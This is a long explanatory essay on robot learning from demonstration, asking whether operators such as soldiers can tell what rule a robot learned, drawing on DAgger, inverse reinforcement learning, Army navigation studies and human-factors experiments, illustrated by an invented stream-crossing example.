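# Can field operators tell what a robot learned from their demonstrations?

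## How a robot learns from demonstrations and what its teacher can see

In learning from demonstration, a person teaches a robot a task by showing it the task instead of writing code. The person steers the robot through the work, moves its arm by hand, or does the job in front of a camera or on a screen, and a learning method turns the examples into behavior. Researchers have worked on the idea for more than thirty years under several names, most commonly imitation learning. Some intend it for experts, who use it to produce movements that are hard to program. Others intend it for operators, meaning soldiers, growers, factory workers and anyone else who uses a robot in their own work but is not a programmer or roboticist.

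The argument for letting operators teach robots is that workplaces vary too much for anyone to program a robot for each one in advance. Chernova and Thomaz (2014), in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, contrast a robot vacuum cleaner, which needs little more than a flat floor, with a robot that cleans kitchens. Every kitchen has its own layout and rules, such as keeping a certain knife out of the dishwasher because it rusts. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, describe the same problem in ornamental horticulture, where companies grow many kinds of plant and retailers change packaging with the season.

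The operator has to decide when the robot is ready. This is harder than it looks, because a robot can reproduce every demonstration and still have learned something other than what the operator meant to teach.

### The teaching loop

A robot taught by demonstration learns a policy, which is a mapping from what it senses to what it does. In a small project described in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) taught a cheap tabletop arm to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. One operator gave the demonstrations by moving a "leader" arm, whose motion the robot copied. Each demonstration lasted about 17 seconds and was recorded at 30 frames a second, giving some 500 frames. Each frame paired what the robot sensed (two camera images and its joint positions) with the action the operator had it take. A learning method then adjusted the weights of a neural network until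 its output came close to the operator's action, frame by frame. The arm then attempted the task alone, and each such attempt is called a run. In ordinary teaching, the operator watches some runs, gives more demonstrations where the robot did badly, and has the policy retrained from scratch.

The loop exists because a policy that fits the demonstrations well may still perform poorly when it controls the robot. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that a policy makes small errors, each of which moves the robot slightly off the teacher's path. The robot then meets situations that the demonstrations never covered, where its errors grow. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that the robot meets when it acts on its own.

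Gammelli and colleagues describe two standard remedies. In DAgger, the robot runs its own policy, an expert supplies the right action for each state it visited, and the robot retrains on the old and new state-action pairs together. In other methods, the robot asks for help when its estimated confidence drops below a threshold, or the expert takes over during a run. These corrections add data from situations the robot actually encounters, but they cover the difficult ones only if the robot encounters them while someone is teaching.

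Demonstrations also contain behavior that nobody meant to teach. Cowling's operator tended to wait almost three seconds before moving, and one of the four learning methods apparently treated the wait as part of the task. The arm never started in 106 of 110 runs. With the pause cut from the recordings, it failed to start in 15 of 150. With two other methods, the arm started every time even when trained on the uncut recordings, so identical demonstrations can yield quite different policies. An operator would easily notice an arm that never moves, but could not tell from the demonstrations which policy to expect.

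### Copying actions and inferring goals

All the learning described so far copies the teacher's actions, which roboticists call behavior cloning. The main alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, uses the actions to infer a reward function, a score that the teacher's behavior would maximize, and then looks for a policy that earns a high score. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly. With behavior cloning, the robot learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but may choose badly at one the teacher never visited. A robot that infers rewards might infer that the teacher preferred roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and could apply that preference to streets it has never seen.

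This sounds like a robot that has got the point of the exercise. An invented example shows why it may not have.

A soldier teaches a load-carrying robot to cross streams by steering it across at five places, all of them shallow and with gravel banks. The soldier means "cross where it is shallow," but the rule "cross where there is gravel" fits the five demonstrations equally well. A robot that learned the gravel rule would cross safely at places like these, but it would also enter deep water beside gravel.

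Learning a rule that fits the demonstrations but differs from what the teacher meant is misgeneralization. Inferring the goal does not remove the problem, since a reward for shallow water and a reward for gravel explain the five crossings equally well. Gammelli and colleagues call inverse reinforcement learning "inherently ill-posed" for this reason: many reward functions lead to the same best policy. The mathematics is short. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, here the shallowness of the water and the gravel on the bank. The value of a policy is then w · μ, where w holds the weights and μ holds the total of each feature that the policy can expect to collect, with later amounts discounted. If the teacher's behavior is the best available, the right weights must satisfy

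w · μ(teacher) ≥ w · μ(any other policy).

Setting every weight to zero satisfies this condition, and so do many more plausible choices. Designers therefore add a criterion for choosing among them. One method selects the reward that gives the teacher's policy the widest margin over other policies, while another selects the reward that assumes the least beyond the evidence.

A third method, apprenticeship learning, stops trying to find the true weights. It looks for a policy whose feature totals come within a small distance ε of the teacher's. If the weights have length at most 1, then

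|w · μ(robot) − w · μ(teacher)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(robot) − μ(teacher)‖ ≤ ε,

so the robot does almost as well as the teacher by the teacher's own standard, whatever reward it has inferred. That is a real guarantee, but it holds only where the totals match. At the five gravel-banked shallows they match perfectly for a robot that cares about nothing but gravel. At a deep place with gravel they come apart, and the guarantee lapses there.

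More demonstrations of the same kind would not help the soldier. Crossing at a shallow place with mud banks would rule out "only where there is gravel," but not "where it is shallow or where there is gravel." To rule out the second, the soldier would have to lead the robot past a deep place with gravel and cross at a shallow place further on, and the learning method would have to treat not crossing at the deep place as evidence.

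### Starting from a robot foundation model

ACT, Cowling's best-performing method at 100 demonstrations, started with no earlier robot data. Many teachers will now start from a robot foundation model, a large policy that has already learned from many tasks. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes one trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world manipulation. Such models usually still need further training, called fine-tuning, on demonstrations from the place where they will work. *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (Chand and Villa Floran, 2026) notes that users rarely deploy them without fine-tuning, which is typically behavior cloning again.

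Pretraining reduces the number of demonstrations the teacher has to give. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) reports that a pretrained model needed less than 30 percent of the task data that a policy trained from scratch needed for similar results in simulation. Cowling found that with 12 demonstrations, the foundation model π0.5 succeeded in 16 of 40 runs and ACT in 1, but at 100 and 200 demonstrations π0.5 had no measurable lead.

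The size of the gain depends on choices an operator would hardly know about. Chand and Villa Floran compared six models on simulated tasks. On one set of ten tasks, five of the six reached 97 to 99 percent success with all the training data, but with 50 demonstrations, about five per task, success ranged from 31 to 94 percent. Cowling fine-tuned π0.5 in two ways that differed only in which weights could change. One version succeeded in 4 of 110 runs and the other in 130 of 200.

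The newest models may need no fine-tuning. Wojciechowska (2026) reports in *Rewolucja w robotyce?* that Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 attempts a new task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. Skild AI's S1 works from a single video of a person doing the job. It succeeded in 66 percent of attempts at unfamiliar tasks, compared with 9 percent for models given instructions in words, according to 量子位's *硅谷今日最热具身模型！不用后训练，看一遍就学会* (2026). In *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, the roboticist Paxton (2026) suggests that one demonstration might be the perfect way to specify a task, because language leaves so much out. For example, the instruction "Put away the groceries" doesn't specify where the milk goes.

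Paxton is right about the milk, but a demonstration also leaves out the soldier's reasons. It shows where the robot crossed and how fast, but not whether the soldier chose that crossing for its depth or its gravel. With only one example, or five, a foundation model presumably falls back on whatever its earlier training favored. This could work in the soldier's favor if the earlier data contained plenty of robots avoiding deep water, but the soldier cannot tell whether it did by looking at the five demonstrations.

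### Sena and Howard's framework

Sena and Howard set out to measure the teacher in learning from demonstration, whereas most work measures the robot. Their framework offers a compact way to describe what a teacher can and cannot see. Their running example is a robot arm that removes unhealthy plants from a tray with 100 positions.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the plant tray | Can the teacher see it? |
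|---|---|---|---|
| B | The intended task: every way the robot should be able to do it | Picking a plant from any position and dropping it in the bin | The teacher has it in mind, but can seldom list it all |
| b | The demonstrations | The few picks that the teacher showed | Yes |
| R | Everything the robot would do with its present policy, in all conditions | What it would do at each position, inside the tray or out | No |
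| r | The runs that the teacher watches | A handful of picks | Yes |
| Estimate of R | What the teacher believes the robot would do | "It can manage the corners by now" | It is the teacher's own belief |

These pieces form a loop. The learning method turns b into a policy, and running the policy in particular conditions produces r. The teacher combines r with prior beliefs about robots to estimate R, then uses that estimate and their idea of the task to decide what to demonstrate next and when to stop. The estimate is part of the teacher's mental model, the wider picture of what the robot has learned and how it learns.

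R is usually far larger than r, partly because watching the robot takes time. A single pick took Sena and Howard's robot about 25 seconds, so watching it try all 100 positions on the tray would take about 42 minutes, and the teacher would have to start over after every new demonstration. Checking every position would be even harder in a stream, which isn't laid out in a grid like the tray.

Sena and Howard define teaching efficacy as the share of the intended task that the robot can do:

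efficacy = |R ∩ B| / |B|

The bars give the number of members in a set, and R ∩ B is the set of members that R and B share. Teaching efficiency is efficacy divided by the number of demonstrations.

Suppose the soldier's area in the invented example has 40 streams. At 30 of them, only the shallow place has gravel. At the other 10, the gravel lies beside deep water and the shallow place has mud banks. A robot with the shallow rule crosses all 40, so its efficacy is 1, and after five demonstrations the teaching efficiency is 0.20. With the gravel rule, the efficacy is 0.75 and the efficiency is 0.15. If the soldier watches six runs, all at streams where the gravel is in the shallow place, both robots succeed every time. There is only about a 15 percent chance that six streams drawn at random would all be of this kind, but a soldier on a schedule is more likely to use streams near camp than to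 choose at random.

Both measures are limited as a basis for deciding whether to use a robot. Efficiency rewards stopping early, since one demonstration that yields an efficacy of 0.3 scores higher than five that yield a perfect robot. Efficacy does not measure anything the robot does outside B. Sena and Howard chose this deliberately, reasonably arguing that a robot does no harm if it can also pick plants just beyond the edge of the tray. But a robot that halts at the ten bad streams gets the same 0.75 as one that drives into them, and anyone deciding whether to load it with ammunition or medical supplies would want to know which it does.

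The framework also gives exact definitions of three ways in which teaching goes wrong.

- **Incorrect demonstrations** are examples that do not belong to B at all, as when the teacher picks the wrong plant. Efficacy then falls or at best stays where it was.
- **Ambiguous demonstrations** are so similar to earlier ones that they add little or nothing. The teacher has underestimated how much the robot already got from the earlier examples.
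- **Undemonstrated states** are conditions within the task that the robot still cannot handle when the teacher stops teaching. In symbols they are what remains of B after taking away R and b. Here the teacher has overestimated the robot.

Sena and Howard call a demonstration "ambiguous" when it is redundant. This differs from the everyday sense, in which the soldier's five crossings are ambiguous because two rules fit them. In their terms, the soldier gave no incorrect demonstrations, probably gave some ambiguous ones (the robot learned little from the fourth and fifth gravel-banked shallows), and left ten states undemonstrated. Sena and Howard then used these measures in two experiments with novice teachers.

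### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Saying that an operator "understands" what a robot has learned can mean that the operator has seen the robot succeed, knows where it will fail, or can state the rule it follows. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true without the others. Chernova and Thomaz wrote that users will need ways to find out what a robot knows and why it behaves as it does, which would require at least two of these kinds of understanding.

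Whether the robot succeeded is a question about r, the runs that somebody watched. It is the easiest question to answer, though the answer is not fully reliable. When Cowling tested the same policy twice on the same ten ball placements, the two scores differed by 2 successes on average, so a robot that scores seven out of ten one day and nine the next may well not have changed. The operator's score sheet also didn't match the recordings in 27 of 1,340 runs.

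Knowing where the robot will fail means having an estimate of R that is accurate across B, including the parts that nobody has tried. From six clean crossings near camp, the soldier can judge whether the robot succeeds but learns almost nothing about where it will fail. The soldier can know where it will fail without understanding why. For example, someone who has seen it wade in too deep at three bends can keep it away from them without knowing what they have in common.

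An operator who can predict what the robot will do may still not know what rule it follows, and Sena and Howard's framework does not represent that rule. R records what the robot would do, not why, so the framework treats two rules as equal if they produce the same behavior everywhere in B. This is reasonable as long as B stays the same. If the unit moves to a valley where gravel and shallow water no longer occur together, a rule based on gravel and a rule based on shallow water can produce different behavior, and the framework should no longer treat them as equal.

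The rule has practical uses that a list of bad places lacks, because a soldier who suspects gravel knows what to demonstrate next and which new streams to worry about. To predict where the robot will fail, somebody also has to find out which gravel banks have deep water beside them. The policy may not contain anything as neat as a rule, however. Cowling's better version of π0.5 came from training a part of the network with 693 million weights, and "it goes for gravel" would be at most a good short description of what such a network does. The description is still useful as a prediction, which the soldier can check by tying a rope to the robot and running it once at a deep place with gravel banks.

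## The case that operators can judge a robot by watching and correcting it

Most operators would put the robot to work, watch it, and take the controls when it went wrong. Few would go looking for a deep place with gravel banks. There is a good case that watching and correcting the robot is enough to judge it.

The operator usually knows the task better than the engineers who built the robot, including the parts that nobody has written down. A soldier who has crossed a lot of streams can often see that the robot is heading for trouble. Corrections also address the situations that the policy handles badly, often ones that the operator would never have thought to demonstrate. The case is strongest if the operator stays with the robot after it goes into use, because the operator can then fix failures as they come up and nobody has to predict them all. Weeks of work without a correction then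 seem a good reason to rely on the robot.

### Why corrections help

The benefit of corrections can be put in numbers. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, and compared it with plain copying. Take a task of T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. Suppose a policy picks a different action from the expert's in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. If J is the expected total cost of a run, then

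J(robot) ≤ J(expert) + εT².

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound allows up to 0.01 × 100² = 100 extra failures in a run of 100 steps. A policy that is 99 percent right on the demonstrations could therefore fail at every step without violating the bound.

That is a worst case, but milder assumptions still produce many errors. Suppose the first mistake puts the robot in a state it never recovers from, so every later step is wrong too. The chance that this has happened by step t is 1 − 0.99^t, which adds up to about 37 wrong steps out of 100 on average.

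Ross and colleagues saw something like this in the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, where they trained a policy to copy a planning program. The program always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The policy therefore never learned what to do when Mario was right against one, and he often got stuck there. More demonstrations did not help, since the program never put Mario in that position.

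DAgger gets the missing examples by letting the learner make its mistakes:

1. The expert does the task, and the learning method trains a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The robot runs that policy. In some versions the expert keeps control for part of the time in early rounds, so that the robot spends less time in places a better policy would never reach.
3. The expert supplies the right action for every state that the robot visited.
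4. These new pairs join all the earlier ones, and the method trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. After N rounds of steps 2 to 4, the method keeps whichever policy did best in validation.

The bound is now

J(robot) ≤ J(expert) + uεT + a constant.

Here ε is the error that the best available policy makes on the states collected over all the rounds. The new term, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a mistake affects only the step where it happens, u is 1 and the main term is 1 × 0.01 × 100 = 1, compared with a limit of 100 for plain copying.

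DAgger also did better than copying alone in practice, in a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space. A human expert supplied the steering for each image. Copying alone did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all much alike. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each.

A stream is a harder case than a race track because u is larger. When the kart fell off the track, the game put it back in the middle. If a robot drives into deep water, even the best driver may be unable to get it out. One wrong action then ruins the rest of the run, so u is close to T and the main term is 100 × 0.01 × 100 = 100 again. Ross and colleagues note that in the worst case, correction does no better than copying. The strong guarantee for corrections therefore applies to mistakes the operator can undo, but a soldier most needs to know about the ones that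 are permanent.

The guarantee is also limited to average performance in conditions like those in which the expert gave corrections. The kart, for example, raced on the same track throughout. If the soldier corrects the robot only at streams near camp, ε applies only to streams like those. If the gravel rule never fails there, the soldier could run DAgger correctly for a month without collecting an example that contradicts it.

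### Learning from takeovers

DAgger requires the expert to supply an action for every state, including those where nothing went wrong. A soldier walking behind a robot is more likely to take over, drive it out of trouble and hand control back.

Takeovers are easier to give but contain less information. The learning method gets the operator's actions only from the moment the operator steps in. If the robot makes a poor choice that causes no trouble, or the operator is looking elsewhere, the data contains no correction. DAgger's bound assumes the expert's action is available in every visited state, so it doesn't directly apply to takeovers. If the method also treats uninterrupted driving as approved, five lucky crossings beside gravel count as five more examples in favor of gravel. How well a takeover method works therefore depends partly on how well the operator watches.

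### Teaching a ground robot where to drive

The US Army has tried this on real vehicles. In *Robot navigation from human demonstration*, Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment (2019) used a handful of demonstrations, each a drive from a starting point to a goal, to teach a four-wheeled robot how to choose its path.

Their method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The robot builds a map in which each square records whether it contains an obstacle, road or grass, and how near those things are. The reward for a square is a weighted sum of these features. The method assumes that a driver is more likely to choose a path with a higher total reward:

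P(path) ∝ exp(total reward of the path).

Training adjusts the weights until the expected feature totals along the model's paths match the totals along the human's. Of all the models that achieve this match, the method picks the one that adds the fewest assumptions beyond the demonstrations. To reach a new goal, the robot searches for the path with the highest total reward.

Wigness and colleagues taught three behaviors this way. They then measured the average distance of the robot's path from one a human had driven between the same points. For comparison, they ran a standard planner that had information only about obstacles.

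| Behavior | Demonstrations | Test routes | Average distance from the human's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the road, close to the grass | 6 | 9 | Smaller than the standard planner's on 8 of the 9 |
| Stay close to buildings, out of sight | 4 | 1 | 1.4 m, against 5.2 m |
| Keep to the road edge but go around danger zones | 12 | 3 | 0.8 to 1.7 m, against 1.0 to 1.7 m |

The standard planner is a weak baseline, since it had no information about road edges or danger zones. Still, these are good results for so little teaching. The six road-edge demonstrations came from a paved intersection in grassy woodland, and the nine test routes were in a mock village with dirt and gravel roads.

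Live correction comes closest to what optimists have in mind. The operator holds down two triggers on a game controller, drives the robot along a better path, and releases them. The robot retrains for at most 30 seconds on all the demonstrations so far, then carries on. In the scenario Wigness and colleagues describe, the robot started with random weights and drove onto the grass after three demonstrations of driving along the road edge. After a fourth, it followed the road edge on the next command. Later it planned a path straight through a danger zone, but after two more demonstrations it planned around such zones.

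In this one scenario, the loop worked as its supporters say it should. A person saw the fault and fixed it in the field within minutes, without touching any code. But the robot could learn to avoid the danger zones only because somebody had also given it a map layer marking them. Without that layer, corrective driving would not have helped, because there would have been no feature for the new weight to apply to.

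On the ninth test route, the robot left the road, and Wigness and colleagues suspect this was because the road was narrower and had less grass beside it. The robot had learned from places where road and grass went together, much as the soldier's robot had learned from places where gravel and shallow water did. Its demonstrations had not settled how it should drive on a road like this one. Anyone watching would have seen it leave the road, and another demonstration might well have corrected the behavior. But a person who had watched it only at the intersection would have had little reason to expect the failure.

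Wigness and colleagues describe the driver only as a human or a "human teammate." In *Army researchers teaching robots to be more reliable teammates for Soldiers*, Brady (2018) presents the technique as one for soldiers to use but does not say that a soldier did any of the teaching.

### Tuning a navigation system from one drive

A second Army project gave the robot much less to learn. Navigation systems have settings, such as a top speed and a safety margin around obstacles, which an expert normally has to adjust for each new place. *APPLD* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) kept the existing system and used a demonstration to choose its settings.

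They tested this on a small wheeled robot in a maze. The demonstration was a single drive of 52 seconds. An algorithm looked for points where the laser readings or the driving changed character, and cut the recording into four segments: a curving passage, a field of obstacles, a narrow corridor and an open space. For each segment, a search program tried different values of eight settings. It looked for the values θ that minimized the average of

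‖a − G(x; θ)‖²,

where a is the human's command at a given moment and G(x; θ) is the command that the navigation system would have given from the same sensor readings x. Xiao and colleagues also trained a small neural network to recognize the four kinds of place from laser readings, so that the robot could switch settings as it drove.

The learned settings make sense. The default top speed was 0.5 meters per second, and the search raised it to 0.8 in the curving passage and 0.7 among the obstacles. It narrowed the safety margin in the passage and widened it among the obstacles. The search took about eight hours on a laptop, so an operator could not do this between runs.

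Xiao and colleagues report that the tuned robot did better than the same robot with its default settings and better than the person who had taught it. They also report that a second robot did better when tuned this way than with settings chosen by experts. The U.S. Army's *Soldiers could teach future robots how to outperform humans* (2020) adds that the tuned system was faster and failed less often than the untuned one, and was often faster than its teacher.

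The teacher in the maze was one of the paper's authors, who had played video games but did not know how the planner worked. Not knowing the planner makes this person a fair stand-in for an operator in that respect, but hardly in others. The Army listed tests with soldiers as a next step.

APPLD is good evidence that people can teach a robot without understanding how it works internally. It also limits the harm that bad teaching can do, because the existing navigation system still drives the robot and checks for collisions. It is weaker evidence that the teacher knows what the robot has learned. The demonstration took place in the same environment where the robot would later drive, and nobody can infer from a fast lap of the maze which of its four sets of settings the robot would choose in a fifth kind of place, or what it would do there.

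Several of the same researchers soon wrote in *APPLR* (Xu, Dhamankar and colleagues, 2020) that learning from a human demonstration "limits deployment to the training environment" and holds performance to the demonstrator's level. The second criticism is odd, since APPLD's robot had outperformed its demonstrator. The first is the one that matters to an operator, and the researchers responded by removing the human from the teaching and having the robot learn its settings by trial and error in many simulated environments.

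### The river-crossing plan

*Army robots get driver education for difficult tasks* (U.S. Army, 2020) describes a project that the Army and the University of Texas at Austin began in July 2020. Army researcher Craig Lennon gives a scenario in which a robot knows how to cross a danger area but has never crossed a river with the load it now has to carry. While rehearsing the mission, a soldier finds a river in a friendly area and steers the loaded robot across. The soldier repeats the demonstration until the system "can provide assurance" that it has learned to cross safely and by the proper tactical procedure, and then the robot goes on the mission.

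The agreement was for three years. The researchers would test the software in simulation in the first year and move to a Clearpath Warthog, a large wheeled robot, by mid-2022. The project was supposed to end with a system that learned from demonstrations while constantly updating a numerical estimate of its own ability. Lennon hoped that robots could then learn new behaviors in the field without returning for checks, which raises the problem of certifying a system that keeps learning.

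Under the Army's plan, the soldier chooses the river and steers, but the system indicates when the teaching is finished. Lennon argued that soldiers can make informed choices once they understand how confident the robot is. So besides watching and correcting, the plan would need a confidence estimate that held beyond the practice river. Ten clean crossings of one friendly river are evidence only about that river with that load. If the river has gravel at its shallow places, an estimate based on those crossings would be high even if the robot had learned to cross at gravel rather than at shallow water.

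It is unclear what the project delivered, because the Army's account dates from the month the work began and shows only what the Army wanted. University of Texas researchers did publish on a closely related problem, in which a robot sees less of its surroundings than its teacher does. In *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and Cubuktepe, 2023), the robot learns from demonstrations and a specification, a written rule about what the task requires, which helps make up for what the robot cannot see. An earlier paper, *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021), reports that adding specifications let the learner perform about as well as the expert. It is unclear whether the river-crossing agreement supported either paper. Better learning also does not by itself enable a robot to tell a soldier how far to trust it at the next river.

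These papers address a serious problem for corrections. A soldier may judge water depth from ripples that the robot's camera cannot make out. Each correction then pushes the policy toward something the robot can see that tends to go with depth, perhaps gravel. The soldier's corrections would be good, but the robot would learn a worse rule from them than it should.

### What people infer from watching

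So far, the evidence gives good support to the claim that operators can teach a robot by watching and correcting it, but less to the claim that they can judge what it has learned. Studies of what teachers notice are more directly relevant to the claim about judging.

Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, showed 43 people videos of two simulated robots at the beginning, middle and end of their training. One cleaned up dirt in a small grid of squares without breaking the furniture. The other was an arm that pushed a box of medication to a target. Both learned by trial and error. The participants' answers to open questions about what was going on produced 832 statements, which fell into four themes: what the robot was trying to do, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned.

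The researchers describe all four themes as anthropomorphized. In the longer version, *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), they suggest that observers may have credited the robots with more deliberate strategy than they had. This could matter for the cleaning robot, which learned by filling in a table with one number for each move in each situation. An observer who concludes that the robot knows what dirt is will probably expect it to handle dirt somewhere new, but if the robot has never been in that situation, its table will have no useful numbers for it.

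That last step is an inference. Hilpert and colleagues studied what people infer and did not set out to measure whether they were right. Their participants also watched robots that someone else was training, and a soldier with a year's experience of one machine might see much more.

### How teachers read mistakes

In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (Hayes, Moosaei and Riek, 2016), eleven participants taught a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, one limb at a time. After each limb, the robot danced everything it had learned so far and asked whether it had danced correctly. The researchers had programmed it to make one obvious mistake, either adding three extra moves or stopping after one.

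Few tasks would make mistakes easier to see, since everyone knew the dance and the robot stood in front of them and asked whether it had danced correctly. Even so, when Hayes and colleagues first tried out the setup, people sometimes reacted late to a mistake or let it pass, either because they were confused or because they wanted to move on. In the study itself, one participant frowned, sighed, shut their eyes, looked away and then told the robot that it had danced correctly.

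Some participants also watched the robot less after it had made a mistake. One looked away while it performed a whole limb correctly, and two went off to find something else to look at. One complained of losing focus while the robot repeated parts it could already do, and then wondering whether they had missed a mistake. This counts against the idea that long supervision will reveal the faults, because most of it is spent watching a robot do things it can already do. However, one participant watched more closely when the robot retried a limb it had got wrong, as a good teacher should.

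Eight of the eleven said they had thought the robot understood the dance fairly well until it made its first mistake. Five attributed this partly to the robot saying things like "alright" and "ok" after each move, which only meant that it had registered a movement. Nine of the eleven thought they had been good teachers.

A study of eleven people and a dance is limited evidence, and Hayes and colleagues warn against generalizing from it. But the pattern is what one would expect if people assume that a robot understands until its behavior shows otherwise. The soldier's robot would show no sign of misunderstanding until it reached deep water with gravel beside it.

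### Choosing what to teach next

A teacher who deliberately looked for a robot's mistakes would depend less on the ones that happen to turn up. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, asked 34 people how they would help a robot learn better, using the same two tasks. Each person answered after each of six videos, giving 204 answers. The study had no one teach a robot, because the researchers wanted to know what people would do before a particular robot's quirks had shaped their habits.

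The answers led to a framework called TOSS, for triggers, objectives, signals and strategies. A trigger is something the robot does that prompts the teacher to act, such as wandering aimlessly. The objective is what the teacher wants to change. The signal is how the teacher tries to change it, whether by praise or criticism, advice, a demonstration, information, or deliberately doing nothing. The strategy is the teacher's overall approach. Some people acted as coaches and reacted to what the robot did, some wanted to add a sensor or rewrite the program, and some would have changed the task.

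Most of the triggers that Hilpert and colleagues list are successes or failures that a teacher can see in the current run. If the robot has learned a rule that has worked in every run so far, the teacher sees only favorable triggers, which lead to encouragement or to leaving the robot alone. One participant, satisfied with the robot's progress, wrote, "I think the robot has it all." Another would have made sure to "not move anything around after it started to learn the optimal path." Moving things around would help a teacher find out whether the robot had learned the task or only the layout of the room, though keeping them in place may be easier on the robot.

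Other answers gave the optimistic view more support. Teachers often proposed to step in before anything had gone wrong, and one wanted to give the robot "more diverse training scenarios." Some untrained people, then, think of varying the conditions. A soldier who did so would take the robot to a stream with mud banks even without suspecting that the gravel mattered. The study does not show how many people would do this with a real robot and a deadline.

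### Does correcting a robot change how far people trust it?

Even an operator who notices every mistake has to combine them into an overall judgment, and giving corrections might distort that judgment. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, tested this with 153 people and a program that supposedly found faces in photographs. The researchers had drawn all its answers by hand. Each participant looked at three rounds of 30 photographs, with 18 errors in total. Over the rounds, accuracy rose from 70 to 90 percent for some participants, fell from 90 to 70 percent for others, and stayed at 80 percent for the rest.

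Some participants only marked each answer right or wrong. The rest also corrected the errors, believing that the program would learn from their corrections. Those who made corrections thought the program less accurate and trusted it less, whether it had improved or got worse. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an error makes it easier to remember. The effects were small, accounting for roughly 4 to 5 percent of the variation between people. Participants could also tell whether the program was improving or getting worse. On average, they rated the improving program's change best and the worsening one's worst, which supports the case for operators' judgment.

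The follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), makes the effect on trust less certain. It tested the effect of making corrections separately from the effect of believing that the program learned from them. Among 107 people, some of them carried over from the first study, neither made a significant difference to trust. The results therefore do not support the abstract's claim that corrections lowered trust. Still, people who made corrections had a less favorable view of how the program had changed.

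More worrying for operators, people saw changes in the program's accuracy when there were none, which had little to do with corrections. The program was right 80 percent of the time in every round of all the new experiments. With the photographs, people on average thought it was getting worse. In two further experiments, 238 people judged a program that sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks, and they thought it was getting better. Honeycutt and colleagues think the judgments differed because a missed face is plainly an error, while the words that best show a passage's subject are partly a matter of opinion. The two tasks differed in other ways too, so this explanation remains a guess.

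None of these programs was a robot, and each session lasted less than half an hour. But an operator often stops teaching because the robot seems to have improved, and people can evidently get that impression from a program that hasn't changed. An operator with a more accurate sense of the overall success rate could still misjudge how the robot will do at a particular stream. A soldier who has corrected a dozen clumsy approaches to streams near camp may trust the robot too little there, and still trust it too much at the first deep stream with gravel on the bank.

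## The case that successful runs can hide what was learned

After ten successful crossings near camp, the soldier has good reason to think that the robot can cross similar streams. But the crossings are no evidence about whether it uses shallow water or gravel as its cue. A short calculation confirms this.

### What a success is worth

Suppose the soldier starts out thinking the two rules equally likely. By Bayes' rule, each run multiplies the odds between them by how much more probable its result was under one rule than under the other:

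new odds = old odds × P(result | shallow rule) / P(result | gravel rule).

At a shallow crossing with a gravel bank, a robot succeeds 95 percent of the time with either rule. Each success multiplies the odds between the two rules by 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so ten successes leave them even. A failure doesn't change the odds either, since it multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.05 = 1.

At a shallow crossing with a mud bank, a robot that learned the shallow rule still succeeds 95 percent of the time, but one that learned the gravel rule succeeds 10 percent of the time. One success there multiplies the odds of the shallow rule by 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5, which raises its probability from 50 to about 90 percent. One failure instead multiplies the odds by 0.05 / 0.90, which lowers the probability from 50 to about 5 percent.

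Real rules would rarely succeed equally often in familiar places. If the gravel rule succeeded 93 percent of the time there instead of 95, ten successes would raise the probability of the shallow rule to 55 percent. The soldier would need 106 successes in a row to learn as much as from one success at a mud bank, and a robot that succeeds 95 percent of the time would do that less than once in 200 tries.

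However, a success at the mud bank cannot rule out "where it is shallow or where there is gravel." If the soldier starts with all three rules equally likely, a success there leaves that rule and the shallow rule at 47.5 percent each. A soldier who has never thought about gravel also has no particular reason to look for a mud bank.

An optimist could fairly object that the same argument applies to ladders and guide dogs, which people still rely on, since some odd rule fits any finite set of observations. The argument matters in practice only if learning methods often pick up the wrong rule and that rule works well enough in familiar conditions to go unnoticed. Experiments can check whether both are true.

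### Causal confusion

Some of what a robot senses during a demonstration is caused by its teacher's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from pictures of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The rule "brake when the light is on" fits the recordings almost perfectly, but when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it never starts braking. The same network trained with the dashboard covered would drive better, although it would have less information.

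De Haan and colleagues tested this idea on five simulated control tasks and video games. They gave some policies an extra input that revealed the teacher's previous action, such as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the policies matched demonstrations kept back from training with almost no error, but those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In the game *Pong*, the policy given the number matched the kept-back demonstrations better but played worse, so comparing the policies on those demonstrations favored the wrong one.

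An operator would soon notice a car that did not brake, but might miss the problem if they supervise by taking over. When they brake, the light comes on, and after they hand back control the car keeps braking as it should.

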